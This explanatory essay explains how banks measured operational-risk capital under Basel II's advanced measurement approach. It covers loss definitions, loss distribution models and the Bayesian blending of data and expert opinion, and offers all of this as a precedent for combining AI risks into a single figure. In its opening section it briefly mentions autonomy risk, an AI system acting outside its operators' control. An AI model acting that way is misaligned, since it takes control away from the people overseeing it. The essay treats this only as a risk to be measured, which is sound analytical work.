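# Combining unlike risks in one figure: bank operational-risk capital as a precedent for AI

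## What operational risk is and why banks hold capital against it

Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. For a bank, this includes losses from an embezzling clerk, a flooded data centre, a mistyped payment or a court settlement with cheated customers. These losses have little in common except that they do not come from ordinary lending or moves in market prices. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of central bankers and bank supervisors, first set a minimum amount of shareholders' funds against such losses in its Basel II standard of 2004. Basel II allowed large banks to calculate the amount with their own statistical models, which combined these losses into one figure. The Committee later replaced the models with a simple formula.

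Some researchers and governments worry that an artificial intelligence (AI) system could help someone make a biological weapon (biological risk), carry out or assist attacks on computer networks (cyber risk), or act outside its operators' control (autonomy risk). These risks are also unlike one another, but someone might want to combine them in one figure to compare AI systems or to set a single limit on the danger that any one system may pose.

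### What bank capital does

A bank pays for its loans and other assets partly with borrowed money, much of it customers' deposits, and partly with its own money, called capital. Capital consists of what shareholders paid for their shares plus the profits the bank has kept. Farag, Harland and Nixon warn in *Bank capital and liquidity*, a 2013 Bank of England primer, that talk of "holding" capital can mislead. Capital is a source of funds, and the bank has lent it out or invested it like the rest. Unlike borrowed money, capital doesn't have to be paid back, so losses can reduce it without anyone going unpaid.

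A bank might finance £100 of assets with £92 of deposits and £8 of shareholders' capital. If it loses £5, its capital falls to £3 and the depositors lose nothing. If it loses £10, it has £90 of assets but owes £92, so it is insolvent. This is true whether the loss comes from bad loans, fraud or a fire. Because the same capital absorbs every kind of loss, it makes sense to ask how large all of them combined might be.

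A bank can raise its capital by keeping back profits or selling new shares, as the Bank of England's *What is capital?* explains, but it has reasons not to. The Basel Committee, in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), which sets out the reasoning behind its rules for loan losses, observes that a bank with less capital can put more resources into profitable investments but is more likely to become insolvent. Much of the harm from insolvency falls on other people. Governments insure deposits, lend to banks in an emergency and sometimes rescue them, and Farag and colleagues argue that depositors and investors who expect such help do not discipline a bank as they should. The bank then takes more risk on less capital than it otherwise would, and taxpayers are exposed to the losses. Banks are therefore legally required to hold a minimum amount of capital. Farag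 and colleagues add that the British regulator does not try to prevent every failure, so somebody has to decide how rare failure should be.

### Expected and unexpected loss

Some losses are a normal cost of running a bank. In an example from Farag and colleagues, a bank lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five of them to repay nothing. If it charges the others slightly more than 5% interest, it can expect to get its £100 back. The average loss that a bank foresees is called its expected loss, and the bank can cover it through its prices or through reserves in its accounts.

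Banks hold capital to cover losses in years that turn out much worse than average. In *Basel II*, Himino (2004), then secretary general of the Basel Committee, gives the example of a bank with $1 billion of loans to companies that recovers half of any loan in default. If the bank expects 1% of the loans to default in the coming year, its expected loss is $1 billion × 1% × 50%, or $5 million. If it also believes that in 99.9% of cases no more than 10% will default, the largest loss it must prepare for is $50 million. The $45 million difference is the unexpected loss. Many supervisors and risk managers want banks to hold reserves for the $5 million and capital for the $45 million.

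Operational losses fit the same scheme, though less neatly. Card fraud happens every day in small amounts, and a bank can allow for it in its fees. A trader who hides ruinous bets for years causes a rare but very large loss. A bank cannot lose more on a loan than the borrower owes, but losses from a lawsuit or a rogue trader have no such limit. Banks also don't routinely keep reserves against operational losses. In *Advanced Measurement Approaches*, the chapter of its rulebook on banks' own models, the Basel Committee therefore asked banks to hold capital against both expected and unexpected losses, unless they could show that they already accounted for the expected part.

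### The 99.9% standard

The $50 million in Himino's example is a quantile, a cut-off point in a ranked list. Suppose we had a record of one bank's total losses in each of 1,000 years, with the same business and the same controls, ranked from smallest to largest. The 99.9% loss quantile would be the amount that 999 of the years did not exceed and one did. No such record exists, so it has to be generated with a model.

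The worst case for a lender is losing every loan in a single year, but the Basel Committee considered it wasteful to hold capital against something so unlikely. It instead set the level at 99.9%, so that losses should exceed a bank's capital on average once in a thousand years. The Committee conceded that this might seem rather high, and one of its reasons was to protect against errors in the banks' own estimates. The figure was therefore partly a safety margin from the start and shouldn't be read as a measured chance of survival.

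That reasoning concerned loans, but the Basel Committee adopted its result for operational risk too. Whatever model a bank used, its figure had to meet a standard "comparable to" a one-year horizon and the 99.9th percentile. The Committee did not prescribe the method or the shape of the loss distribution, because practice was still developing.

A one-in-a-thousand chance per year adds up to about 5% over fifty years, and among a thousand banks with unrelated losses, about one a year would lose more than its quantile. The quantile also does not measure the size of that loss, which could be slightly above the quantile or many times higher. Himino presented the new rules with some pride, but he warned that a one-year 99.9% figure "can mean anything", depending on the assumptions and the inputs. He thought that detailed common standards would solve this problem.

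### Why the regulator wants one number

A bank's minimum capital is a percentage of a single total, its risk-weighted assets. The loan portion of that total is the sum of what the bank has lent, with risky loans counting for more than safe ones. The Basel Committee requires total capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets. Capital of the most loss-absorbing kind, mainly ordinary shares and retained profits, must equal at least 4.5% of risk-weighted assets. The Bank of England puts the appropriate benchmark for the British banking system higher, at around 13%, without counting the weaker forms of capital that the 8% includes.

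A bank's total risk-weighted assets must cover credit risk (roughly, the risk that borrowers do not repay), market risk (that prices move against the bank) and operational risk (the rest). Operational risk has no assets to weight, so the rules take the capital requirement for it and multiply by 12.5, the inverse of 8%. A requirement of $400 million becomes $5 billion of risk-weighted assets, and 8% of $5 billion is $400 million again. The method is clumsy, but it measures the risks of fraud and mortgage default on the same scale. A ranking of the bank's risks or a page of red and amber ratings would not be enough, because neither can be added to the total.

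The other attraction was comparison between banks. Himino described Basel II as a common language in which banks, supervisors and investors could discuss risk without first having to work out each other's assumptions. A supervisor could then compare two banks' figures, provided both banks had measured the same thing in the same way.

### A category of leftovers

Banks have always watched credit and market risk, because they make money by taking those risks. Operational risk became a category much later. Allen (2024), in *Reinventing Operational Risk Regulation for a World of Climate Change*, traces it to the 1990s and, following the accounting scholar Michael Power, calls it a "grab-bag" of risks that didn't fit elsewhere. The collapse of Barings Bank in 1995, after its employee Nick Leeson had traded without authorisation, spurred regulators on. Allen sees some unity in the category, in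 that no bank takes on operational risk to profit from it. But she thinks the causes differ so much that they may need very different management, and she argues that a framework built on measurement favours whatever is easiest to measure.

The final figure depends partly on which risks the definition covers. The Basel Committee's current text, *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* (RWA stands for risk-weighted assets), includes legal risk, which covers fines, penalties and private settlements, but excludes strategic and reputational risk. If a bank is fined for misleading its customers, the fine is an operational loss, but any income it loses because other customers then leave does not count.

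The Basel Committee classified losses in two ways. One is by business line, the kind of banking activity in which the loss arose. The Committee's *Standardised approach*, a Basel II chapter no longer in force, lists eight business lines, each with a percentage used in one of Basel II's simpler methods.

| Business line | Typical activities | Percentage of gross income |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate finance | Mergers, share and bond issues | 18% |
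| Trading and sales | Dealing in bonds, shares and currencies | 18% |
| Retail banking | Loans and deposits for households, cards | 12% |
| Commercial banking | Business loans, trade and property finance | 15% |
| Payment and settlement | Transferring and clearing money for clients | 18% |
| Agency services | Safekeeping of clients' securities | 15% |
| Asset management | Running investment funds | 12% |
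| Retail brokerage | Carrying out small investors' orders | 12% |

The other classification is by event type, or what happened. There are seven.

| Event type | Example |
|---|---|
| Internal fraud | A trader deliberately keeps losing trades off the books |
| External fraud | A hacker steals customer data, and the bank bears the cost |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | The bank compensates staff who suffered discrimination |
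| Clients, products and business practices | Sales staff push customers into unsuitable investments, and the bank has to repay them |
| Damage to physical assets | An earthquake wrecks a branch |
| Business disruption and system failures | A software fault stops card payments for a day |
| Execution, delivery and process management | A clerk adds a zero to a transfer, and the bank cannot recover the money |

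Eight business lines and seven event types give 56 combinations. Leeson's losses would fall under internal fraud in trading and sales. The event types classify losses by what happened rather than by their underlying cause, so one cause can produce losses in several types. The Basel Committee uses climate change as an example. Storm damage to a building counts as damage to physical assets, but a lawsuit over a fund that the bank had falsely sold as green falls under clients, products and business practices.

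Allen reports that internal and external fraud, client and product failures, and execution errors have been the most frequent events, while physical damage and system failures have been rarer but potentially very large. Any single figure for operational risk therefore has to combine event types that have a long record with others that have hardly any.

### Basel II's three options

Basel II gave banks three ways to calculate the requirement. The simplest, described in the Basel Committee's *Basic indicator approach*, was 15% of a bank's average gross income over the previous three years, leaving out any year in which income was not positive. Gross income here means net interest plus net income from other sources, such as fees, before operating expenses. The second method applied a separate percentage, from 12% to 18%, to the income of each business line and added up the results. A bank with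 annual gross income of €7 billion from retail banking and €3 billion from trading and sales would need €1.5 billion in capital under the first method and €1.38 billion under the second. Under the third, the advanced measurement approach (AMA), a bank calculated the figure with its own model, subject to its supervisor's approval.

The simpler options used gross income as a proxy for the size of the business, which is only loosely related to risk. Two banks with the same income had to hold the same capital, even if one had just suffered a ruinous fraud and the other had a spotless record. The AMA was meant to distinguish between them. In *The advanced measurement approach for banks*, an account of its adoption at the South African group FirstRand, Lubbe and Snyman call it the only option that responded to risk. The reasons they give for choosing it include a possible saving in capital and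 the wish for better risk management.

### From Basel II to the present

The Basel Committee's first capital accord, in 1988, dealt mainly with credit risk and did not mention operational risk. A short conceptual paper on the subject followed in 1998, three years after Barings collapsed. The Committee released Basel II on 26 June 2004 and completed the text in June 2006.

After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, many banks' losses from misconduct and other operational failures exceeded the capital that the rules had required them to hold against such losses. In March 2016 the Committee proposed replacing the AMA and both simpler options with one formula, the standardised measurement approach. It adopted a revised version in December 2017 as part of the Basel III reforms. This new standardised approach has the same name as Basel II's middle option but little else in common with it. It starts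 from a measure of the bank's size and can adjust the result for the bank's past losses.

The Committee postponed the start in March 2020, and the new approach, which does not allow internal models, took effect in the Basel framework on 1 January 2023. Basel standards bind a bank only once its country has written them into law, so when a bank had to give up its model depends on where it operates.

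## What counted as a loss, and what money left out

A bank could add a fraud to a flood because it measured both by the money it lost. If a cashier steals €40,000, a burst pipe ruins €60,000 of equipment and a former employee wins €100,000 in a discrimination case, the bank has lost €200,000. This total doesn't require anyone to decide whether theft is worse than discrimination, but someone must still decide which consequences of each event count as losses and how large each loss was.

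In *Operational Risk*, Goodhart (2001) called operational risk "extremely hard to define". He was discussing the Basel Committee's January 2001 draft, which referred to "direct or indirect loss". The final definition refers only to loss, which in practice came to mean costs that appear in the bank's own accounts.

### What banks recorded

Basel II told banks to record the gross amount of each loss, any money they later got back, the date and some information about the cause. It did not define "gross loss" or "recoveries". The Basel Committee blamed the missing definitions for wide differences in how banks collected their data, in a draft of *Operational Risk*, its 2011 guidelines for banks using the AMA.

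In its current rules, the Basel Committee defines gross loss as the loss before any recoveries and net loss as the loss after them. A recovery is money that the bank later receives from someone else because of the same event, such as an insurance payment or funds that a fraudster returns. A bank can deduct a recovery only after the money has arrived.

Gross loss includes settlements, the fees of outside lawyers and advisers, and the cost of repairs. It also includes legal reserves, the amounts a bank sets aside in its accounts for claims it will probably have to pay. It excludes insurance premiums, routine maintenance contracts and improvements the bank makes after the event. After a burglary, for example, a bank counts the cost of replacing a broken lock but not the cost of installing a better alarm.

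Banks could ignore small losses. In its AMA rules, the Basel Committee gave €10,000 as an example of a suitable threshold and let banks choose others if they stayed broadly in line with similar banks. The threshold is now €20,000, and national supervisors may raise it to €100,000 for larger banks. Banks must add together losses from the same event, so a bank that loses €16,000 in one year and €7,000 in the next from one event has to include the combined loss.

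### What they left out

American regulators told banks to exclude opportunity costs and forgone revenue when counting losses, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance for Data, Modeling, and Model Risk Management* (2014). An opportunity cost is the profit a bank could have made by using its money or staff differently. If a bank's payment system fails for two days, the bank counts what it pays a contractor for repairs but not the fees it would have earned on payments customers couldn't make, even if those fees far exceed the repair bill.

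One practical reason for leaving such costs out is that a bank can take the cost of a repair from an invoice, but has to estimate lost business from what it thinks customers would otherwise have done. The Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)*, a 2006 report on how banks were applying the rules, says that data on opportunity costs could be useful because banks had so few recorded losses, but warns that it could be expensive to collect and hard to check.

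Strategic and reputational risk were harder to exclude consistently, because Basel II defined neither. The Basel Committee's current chapter on the subject, *Definitions and application*, still doesn't define them. In 2006 the Committee found that many banks treated the loss from a disastrous decision by senior managers as strategic, while many others treated it as operational. It worried that a bank could use this uncertainty to leave large losses out of its capital calculation.

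Banks had a similar temptation to classify operational losses as credit losses. Suppose a bank mishandles the documents that entitle it to a borrower's property, and the borrower then defaults. The bank has made an operational mistake, but Basel II treated such losses as credit losses if banks had historically recorded them that way. Some banks calculated their capital for loans using a fixed assumption about how much they would lose in a default. Moving a large loss from operational risk to credit risk could lower these banks' operational-risk capital requirement without raising their credit-risk requirement.

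### Four hard cases

British banks' sales of payment protection insurance show how harm to customers enters the figure. The insurance covered a borrower's repayments after illness or job loss, but banks sold it to many people who could never have claimed on it or who did not know they had bought it. The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, counted more than £38 billion in refunds and compensation paid from 2011 onwards. Under the Basel definitions, a bank's operational loss from such a scandal consists of this redress, fines and legal costs. If a customer fell behind on the rent because of the premiums and later got the premiums back with interest, the bank counts the refund but not the missed rent. If another customer never complained and was never compensated, the bank counts nothing. A bank that compensates everyone therefore records a larger loss than one that made the same sales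 and successfully contested most of the claims.

The current rule on overcharging separates harm from loss even more sharply. If a bank overcharges its customers by €5 million in March because of an operational failure and repays them in October of the same financial year, the Basel Committee says the bank has no operational loss. If it repays them the following February, it has a loss of €5 million, which it cannot offset with the money it overcharged. The customers' experience is much the same in both cases, but in the second the bank's accounts for the first year were wrong.

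A death at work would normally fall under employment practices and workplace safety, which covers personal injury claims and compensation for workers. Suppose an employee dies in an accident, and the bank pays the family €800,000 and its lawyers €100,000, for a gross loss of €900,000. If an insurer then reimburses the bank €700,000, the net loss under the current rules is €200,000. Neither figure estimates the value of the life. A software fault that costs €200,000 after insurance adds the same amount to the total, and if the bank owes the family nothing, the death itself does not add to the total.

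Near misses raise the opposite problem, since they may reveal a serious danger without costing anything. If a clerk sends €50 million to the wrong company and it returns the money that afternoon, the bank's data may show no loss, even though its controls are no better than if the company had kept the money. The Basel Committee reported in 2006 that banks typically did not record a loss when they quickly recovered all the money, though they might record a near miss. Many banks that collected near misses defined them as losses that an operational failure could have caused but didn't. The records were patchy, partly because staff usually began an investigation only after noticing a loss. Banks tended to leave near misses out of their capital calculations, although some used them to develop scenarios of what might go wrong.

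Lawsuits make it difficult to say when a loss happened. Suppose a bank sells misleading investments in 2005, discovers the problem in 2009, sets aside €80 million in 2012 and settles for €100 million in 2015. In 2006 the Basel Committee found that banks generally preferred the accounting date or the settlement date for legal losses. They feared that publicly recognising a possible settlement too early would attract more claims and make them pay more. But a bank that waits until 2015 keeps a loss it has expected for years out of its model. It may also assign more capital to a business that has already corrected the problem, which makes the calculation less credible to the people who run it.

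Banks still differed on when to count a legal loss. The Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2009) covers 42 banks. Eleven put legal losses into their models when they set up a reserve, seven when they discovered the problem and five when they settled. Most of the others used different rules. The Federal Reserve later told American banks to count a legal loss no later than the date of the reserve, and the current Basel rules set the same limit. In the example, the bank would record €80 million in 2012 and the remaining €20 million in 2015.

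### Disagreements about the amount

Even when banks agreed that an event was a loss, they could put different amounts on it. Suppose a bank mistakenly transfers €10 million, gets €7 million back from the recipient a month later and receives €2 million from its insurer. The loss is €10 million before recoveries, €3 million after the recipient's repayment and €1 million after insurance. When the Basel Committee surveyed AMA banks, it found all three measures in use. The second was the most common, with 18 banks using it. The Federal Reserve allowed either of the first two but not the third, because American banks had to be able to calculate their exposure without insurance. The current Basel formula would count the loss as €1 million.

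Damaged property can also be valued in more than one way. A building might stand in the bank's accounts at €2 million, have a market value of €5 million and cost €8 million to rebuild. In 2006 the Basel Committee found banks evenly split between these three ways of valuing the damage. The argument for the accounting value was that an auditor could easily check it, and the argument for the other two was that they came closer to the economic loss. The Committee now has a bank count the fall in accounting value if it abandons a destroyed building, and the cost of rebuilding if it rebuilds. The bank adds clean-up costs in either case.

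The hardest of these disagreements is whether related losses count as one event or many. Suppose hackers steal card details from a bank and use them to take €500 from each of 1,000 customers, and the bank refunds them all. If the bank treats the refunds as one event, it enters a €500,000 loss in the data, but if it treats them as separate events, it enters nothing, because each refund is far below a €10,000 threshold.

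The choice matters even without a threshold. The most common AMA models assume that losses of the same kind happen independently. The yearly total of many small, independent losses doesn't vary much, because bad luck in one place tends to be offset by good luck in another. But a single breach caused all the refunds in this example, so a model that treated them as independent would underestimate the chance of a very bad year. The Basel Committee gave a similar warning about splitting one loss among several business lines and then using the pieces to measure risk.

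Both the Federal Reserve and the Basel Committee tell banks to group losses that have a common trigger. The Federal Reserve also let banks keep such losses separate if their models explicitly accounted for the connection. A data breach has an obvious trigger, but a mis-selling scandal may not. The trigger could be what each salesperson told a customer, the sales targets at each branch or head office's bonus scheme. The same scandal could then count as thousands of events, dozens or one. The Basel Committee tells each bank to write down its criteria for grouping losses and apply them consistently. This makes a bank's choices easier to check, but two banks with different criteria can still get different results.

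### Harm beyond the bank

Each bank records only its own losses. If an outside company runs a bank's computers and pays for the damage when they fail, the Basel Committee does not count that payment as a loss to the bank. It also excludes costs to the bank's customers that nobody makes the bank repay, such as a shop's lost sales while card payments are down.

Allen argues that looking at one bank at a time misses how operational failures spread. Her criticism concerns two of the seven event types: damage to physical assets, and business disruption and system failures. Regulators already recognise that a failure could make one bank unable to pay another. Allen argues that trouble can also pass directly between banks through connected technology, or reach several of them through shared power and telecommunications networks. A storm might knock out a data centre and an electrical grid at the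 same time, and the banks' attempts to recover might then interfere with one another.

This omission was deliberate. Allen quotes a 2001 working paper in which the Basel Committee's risk management group said that its definition "does not include systemic risk", meaning risk to the financial system as a whole, and that it would set the capital charge accordingly. She thinks the omission has become more serious as banks rely on more complicated technology and climate change makes severe weather more common. She considers past losses a poor guide to such failures and thinks supervisors should pay more attention to near misses and to losses that could have happened. For these two event types, she would rely less on capital requirements based on measured risk and more on supervision and a simple requirement that banks fund themselves with more shareholders' money.

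A defender of the rules could reply that capital exists to keep a bank solvent. Harm that never costs a bank anything cannot make it insolvent, and extra capital would not make an employee's death or a customer's distress any less bad. Other laws deal with workplace safety and the treatment of customers. On this view, money is the right unit because the figure has only one purpose, whereas someone comparing biological, cyber and autonomy risks from AI has no ready-made common unit.

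This is a good reason to leave customers' distress out of a capital requirement, but it only partly answers Allen. If a failure at one bank spreads to a second, the second bank has to pay for repairs and perhaps compensation, and those costs do threaten its solvency. The definition of operational risk covers them because it includes losses from external events. But the second bank's own records will include such a loss only if it has had a similar one before.

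## How the advanced measurement approach built one capital figure

The loss distribution approach was the model AMA banks most commonly used to estimate their 99.9% loss quantile. Shevchenko (2008), in *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk*, describes it as a well-known actuarial technique that is also used to model insurers' solvency.

The bank uses its records of individual losses to estimate how often losses occur and how large they tend to be. A computer then uses these estimates to simulate as many yearly totals as the bank needs. The bank works from individual losses because five years of records may contain thousands of them but only five yearly totals, which are too few to estimate the yearly total directly.

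### Choosing the units of measure

A bank first sorted its losses into units of measure, groups whose loss distributions it estimated separately. It could use Basel's 56 combinations of business line and event type or its own groups, provided it could still assign its past losses to those standard categories.

Losses in the same unit should resemble one another. American rules did not allow a bank to combine activities or events with demonstrably different risk profiles. *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (Shevchenko and Peters, 2013) reproduces the results of a 2004 survey by American regulators, which covered losses of $10,000 or more at 23 American banks. External fraud in retail banking made up 34% of these losses by number but less than 3% of the money. Client and product failures that the banks had listed under "other" instead of one of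 the eight business lines made up 0.4% of the number and 67% of the money. A single distribution fitted to both groups would not describe either of them accurately, which helps to explain the rule.

Smaller units are more uniform, but each contains fewer losses to estimate from. The Federal Reserve encouraged fine divisions where a bank had enough data to support them. A bank without enough data could merge units if it had a credible business reason, and it was supposed to check from time to time whether it had collected enough to separate them again.

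### How often losses occur

For each unit, the bank then estimates the probability of having no losses in a year, one loss, two losses and so on. Most American banks using this approach chose the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate. Its only parameter is that average, usually written λ (lambda), and the probability of exactly *n* events in a year is

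$$\Pr(N=n)=\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{n}}{n!}$$

A bank that has recorded 14 system outages in seven years would set λ at 2. The formula then gives a 14% chance of no outages in a year, a 27% chance of one, a 27% chance of two, and about a 5% chance of five or more.

In a Poisson distribution the variance, a measure of how much the count varies from year to year, always equals the average. A bank whose counts vary more than that can use the negative binomial distribution, which has a second parameter for the variation.

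### How large losses are

The distribution of loss sizes, or severity, is harder to choose. A common choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. One parameter sets the middle of the curve and another, σ (sigma), sets its width. If the median loss is €50,000, one loss in a thousand will exceed about €1.1 million when σ is 1 and about €24 million when σ is 2.

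The lognormal often fits a bank's losses reasonably well overall, but the capital figure depends mostly on the very largest. A bank could therefore model these separately. It would choose a high threshold, use its actual loss records below the threshold, and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which larger losses exceeded it. Under this distribution, the probability that a loss exceeds the threshold by more than *y* is

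$$\Pr(Y>y)=\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where β (beta) sets the scale and ξ (xi), if it is above zero, sets how heavy the tail is. The reason for choosing this formula is mathematical. For a wide range of distributions, the excesses over a threshold come closer and closer to this pattern as the threshold rises.

Suppose β is €1 million. If ξ is 0.5, 1% of the losses above the threshold will exceed it by more than €18 million. If ξ is 1, about 5% will. When ξ is 1 or above, the distribution has no finite average, because rare losses are so large that they outweigh all the others. Shevchenko cites an analysis of bank data collected in 2002 that reported such values for some business lines. Modest errors in estimating ξ can therefore have a very large effect on the capital figure.

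The bank also has to allow for the small losses it never recorded. Suppose it records 20 card frauds a year above its threshold, and its severity distribution implies that 60% of all card frauds fall below the threshold. The 20 recorded frauds are then 40% of the total, so the bank should simulate an average of 50 a year. If it already knows the total of its small losses, it can instead leave the count at 20 and add the yearly average of the small losses at the end. Shevchenko finds that a bank that ignores the missing losses when fitting the severity distribution will typically underestimate its capital significantly.

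The Federal Reserve observed that loss sizes usually differ dramatically between units, and it expected banks to test several distributions for each unit. It also expected them to adjust old losses for inflation where feasible, because the method assumes that the distribution of loss sizes stays the same over time.

### One simulated year

Once every unit has a frequency distribution and a severity distribution, the bank can simulate a year. For each unit, the computer draws a number of events from the frequency distribution and then draws that many losses from the severity distribution. The year's total is

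$$Z=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{i=1}^{N_j}X_{ij}$$

$Z$ is the bank's total operational loss for the year, $J$ is the number of units of measure, and $j$ labels a particular unit. $N_j$ is the number of loss events in unit $j$ that year, and $X_{ij}$ is the size of the $i$-th loss in that unit. The inner sum adds up the losses within one unit, and the outer sum adds those totals across all units.

The table shows one simulated year for an imaginary bank with three units. To keep it short, the bank has very few card frauds.

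| Unit of measure | Average events per year (λ) | Events drawn | Losses drawn | Total for the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | 5 | 6 | €12,000; €15,000; €18,000; €22,000; €31,000; €52,000 | €150,000 |
| Client lawsuits | 0.5 | 1 | €2,400,000 | €2,400,000 |
| System outages | 2 | 3 | €40,000; €90,000; €320,000 | €450,000 |
| **Whole bank** | | **10** | | **€3,000,000** |

The lawsuit accounts for 80% of the total, although the bank has such a lawsuit only once every two years on average. In the next simulated year the bank may have no lawsuit and lose €400,000, and in another a lawsuit may cost it €90 million.

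In the simulation, a card fraud, a lawsuit and an outage differ only in how often they happen and how much they cost. Other information about a loss affects the capital figure only if it changes the loss's frequency or size.

### Reading off the quantile

The computer repeats the procedure many times and ranks the yearly totals. With 1,000,000 simulated years, the 99.9% loss quantile is about the 1,000th-largest total, because 0.1% of 1,000,000 is 1,000.

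Another run would produce a slightly different answer, because the computer would draw different numbers. Shevchenko gives a formula for the size of this error. With 1,000,000 simulated years, the 95% confidence interval for the model's true quantile runs from roughly the 1,060th-largest total to the 940th-largest. With 100,000 years, the interval is proportionally much wider, from about the 120th-largest to the 80th-largest.

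A bank can make this error as small as it likes by simulating more years. But the extra years add no information about the bank beyond the records and opinions used to choose the distributions. If the bank has set the average number of lawsuits too low, the capital figure will still be wrong, however precisely the simulation estimates it.

### Four sources of information

A bank's own records contain few very large losses, and none for some units. The Basel Committee therefore required every AMA bank to use four inputs: its own losses, losses at other banks, scenario analysis, and factors describing its business environment and internal controls.

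Basel II required at least five years of internal loss data, or three when a bank first moved to the AMA. The bank could fit its distributions to this data or use it to check distributions built from other information. The Federal Reserve preferred longer periods, which are more likely to include an unusually large loss, and it discouraged banks from leaving such losses out. For example, a bank that no longer made subprime mortgages might still need to count its old losses from selling them, because they could reveal weaknesses in how it handled other products.

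External losses give a bank some evidence about disasters it has not had. Société Générale lost €4.9 billion in 2008 through unauthorised trades, and any bank with a trading floor could ask whether the same might happen there. Some companies sell databases of publicly reported losses, and banks also pool their records through consortia such as ORX, whose members report losses above €20,000. These data are difficult to use directly because the other banks may be much larger or do different business. They also tend to leave out companies that collapsed, so they may miss some of the worst losses.

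In scenario analysis, experienced managers and risk specialists estimate how likely and how costly a severe event would be. Many know little statistics, so the wording of the questions matters. Shevchenko and Peters report that, in the few published studies, operational-risk experts understood questions about how often a loss would exceed a given amount. Suppose the lawyers at the imaginary bank expect a lawsuit costing more than €50 million about once every 40 years. The bank has one lawsuit every two years on average, or 20 in 40 years, so one lawsuit in 20 should cost more than €50 million. The bank can then choose a severity distribution that gives this proportion. Shevchenko and Peters consider such opinions very subjective and think a bank should combine them with data on actual losses.

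Loss records also lag behind changes in the bank. Past losses may overstate a bank's present risk if it has closed a business or replaced an unreliable computer system, or understate it if its number of transactions has doubled. Business environment and internal control factors are indicators of such changes, and a bank could use them to raise or lower its final figure or to give some past losses more weight. The Basel Committee required a bank that took credit for better controls to also account for any added risk from growth and greater complexity.

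The Committee did not fix the weight of each input. It accepted that loss data might give unreliable estimates for a business line with a heavy tail and few recorded losses, and that banks could then give more weight to scenarios and control factors. It also told banks not to count the same thing twice. If managers have already lowered their scenario estimates because of a new fraud filter, the bank should not lower its capital again because the filter has improved its control score.

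### Ways of combining them

The simplest methods were improvised. A bank might fit a severity distribution to its own and other banks' losses combined, but estimate frequency from its own losses alone. *The Quantification of Operational Risk* (Lambrigger, Shevchenko and Wüthrich, 2007) gives this as an example of what banks did without a sound mathematical framework. It quotes a risk executive who said of mixing internal and external data, "I don't think anybody has a solution for that at the moment."

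A bank could also take a weighted average. If it has two outages a year and similar banks have four, a weight of 75% on its own experience gives an estimate of 2.5. But someone has to choose the 75%. To avoid an arbitrary choice, the bank can give more weight to the more precise estimate. If the variance of its own estimate is 1 and that of the industry estimate is 4, its own estimate gets a weight of 80% and the result is 2.4. Shevchenko and Peters describe this as probably the easiest and most flexible of the improvised methods. But it assumes that both figures are unbiased estimates of the same thing, and they doubt this holds for internal and external data, since other banks may really have more outages.

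Banks could also use the weights to reduce their capital. The Federal Reserve said it would look especially closely at any mix of internal and external data that produced a lower figure than the bank's internal data alone.

Bayesian updating is more systematic. The bank starts with a prior, a distribution that expresses what it believes about a parameter and how sure it is. It then revises the prior as losses occur. In an example from Shevchenko and Peters, an expert expects 0.5 losses a year of a certain kind and gives a two-thirds chance that the true average is between 0.25 and 0.75. They represent this belief with a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities, with parameters α ≈ 3.407 and β ≈ 0.147. If the bank then records a total of *S* losses in *T* years, its new estimate is

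$$\hat{\lambda}=\frac{\beta(\alpha+S)}{1+\beta T}$$

After one year without a loss, the estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.436, and after a second it falls to about 0.39. An estimate based only on the records would be zero in both years, implying that such losses never happen. If the bank had instead suffered three losses in the first year, its estimate would have risen to about 0.82, compared with three a year based on the records alone.

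The formula gives the records a weight of βT/(1 + βT) and the expert's opinion the rest, so the opinion matters less each year. Shevchenko and Peters tested this on 25 years of simulated losses with a true average of 0.6 a year. The expert's guess of 0.5 was too low, and by chance no losses occurred in the first four years. While the bank had few years of data, the Bayesian estimate was more accurate than one based on the records alone. The two estimates were very close after about eight years, and both reached the true value after about 12.

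This correction takes much longer for rare events. In the example, ten years of records would have a weight of about 60%. If the expert had expected one loss every 200 years, with the same proportional uncertainty, ten years of records would have a weight of about 1.4%. The bank would then be relying almost entirely on the expert, as it often had to for events such as a severe lawsuit or a rogue trader.

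Lambrigger and colleagues extended the method to three sources, using industry data to set the prior and updating it with the bank's own losses and its experts' opinions. Their model treats the opinions as separate evidence, which they say makes sense if the experts disregard the recorded losses when forming their opinions. This condition is hard to meet, since managers usually know about the large losses in their own departments. If a recent lawsuit has made them more pessimistic, the model will count it twice, once as a loss and once through their opinions. The model also assumes that the experts are right on average. Lambrigger and colleagues say that perhaps only the regulator could detect a bias, because only the regulator sees every bank.

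### The default rule: add the units' figures

The simulated year in the table combined losses from the three units before the bank calculated any quantile. A bank could use this method for its capital requirement only if its supervisor accepted its assumptions about whether losses in different units tend to be large in the same year. For example, the bank might assume that the units' losses are independent, or that fraud losses are more likely to be large in a year when lawsuit losses are large.

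Without that acceptance, the bank had to calculate a 99.9% quantile for each unit separately and add the results. Suppose the separate quantiles are €1 million for card fraud, €60 million for lawsuits and €15 million for outages. They add up to €76 million. If the supervisor lets the bank simulate the units together, the 1,000th-largest total might be only €64 million, because few of the simulated years have very large losses in all three units. The €12 million difference is the diversification credit.

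Adding the quantiles is equivalent to assuming that the worst years for fraud, lawsuits and outages always coincide. Shevchenko and Peters point out that with heavy-tailed losses the true combined quantile can be even higher than the sum, so this is not always the most cautious assumption.

The Basel Committee required the bank to validate its correlations and show that its method for estimating them was sound and allowed for uncertainty, particularly in periods of stress. The bank also had to use scenarios to examine what would happen if several large losses occurred at once.

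### Deductions for expected loss and insurance

A bank could subtract its expected loss from the quantile if it could show that it already covered that loss in other ways. This subtraction only makes sense if the modelled loss has a finite mean, and a generalised Pareto distribution with ξ at 1 or above does not have one.

A bank could also reduce its capital to reflect its insurance, but by no more than 20% of its total operational-risk requirement. If the requirement was €500 million and the bank calculated a €150 million reduction for its policies, it could deduct only €100 million, leaving €400 million.

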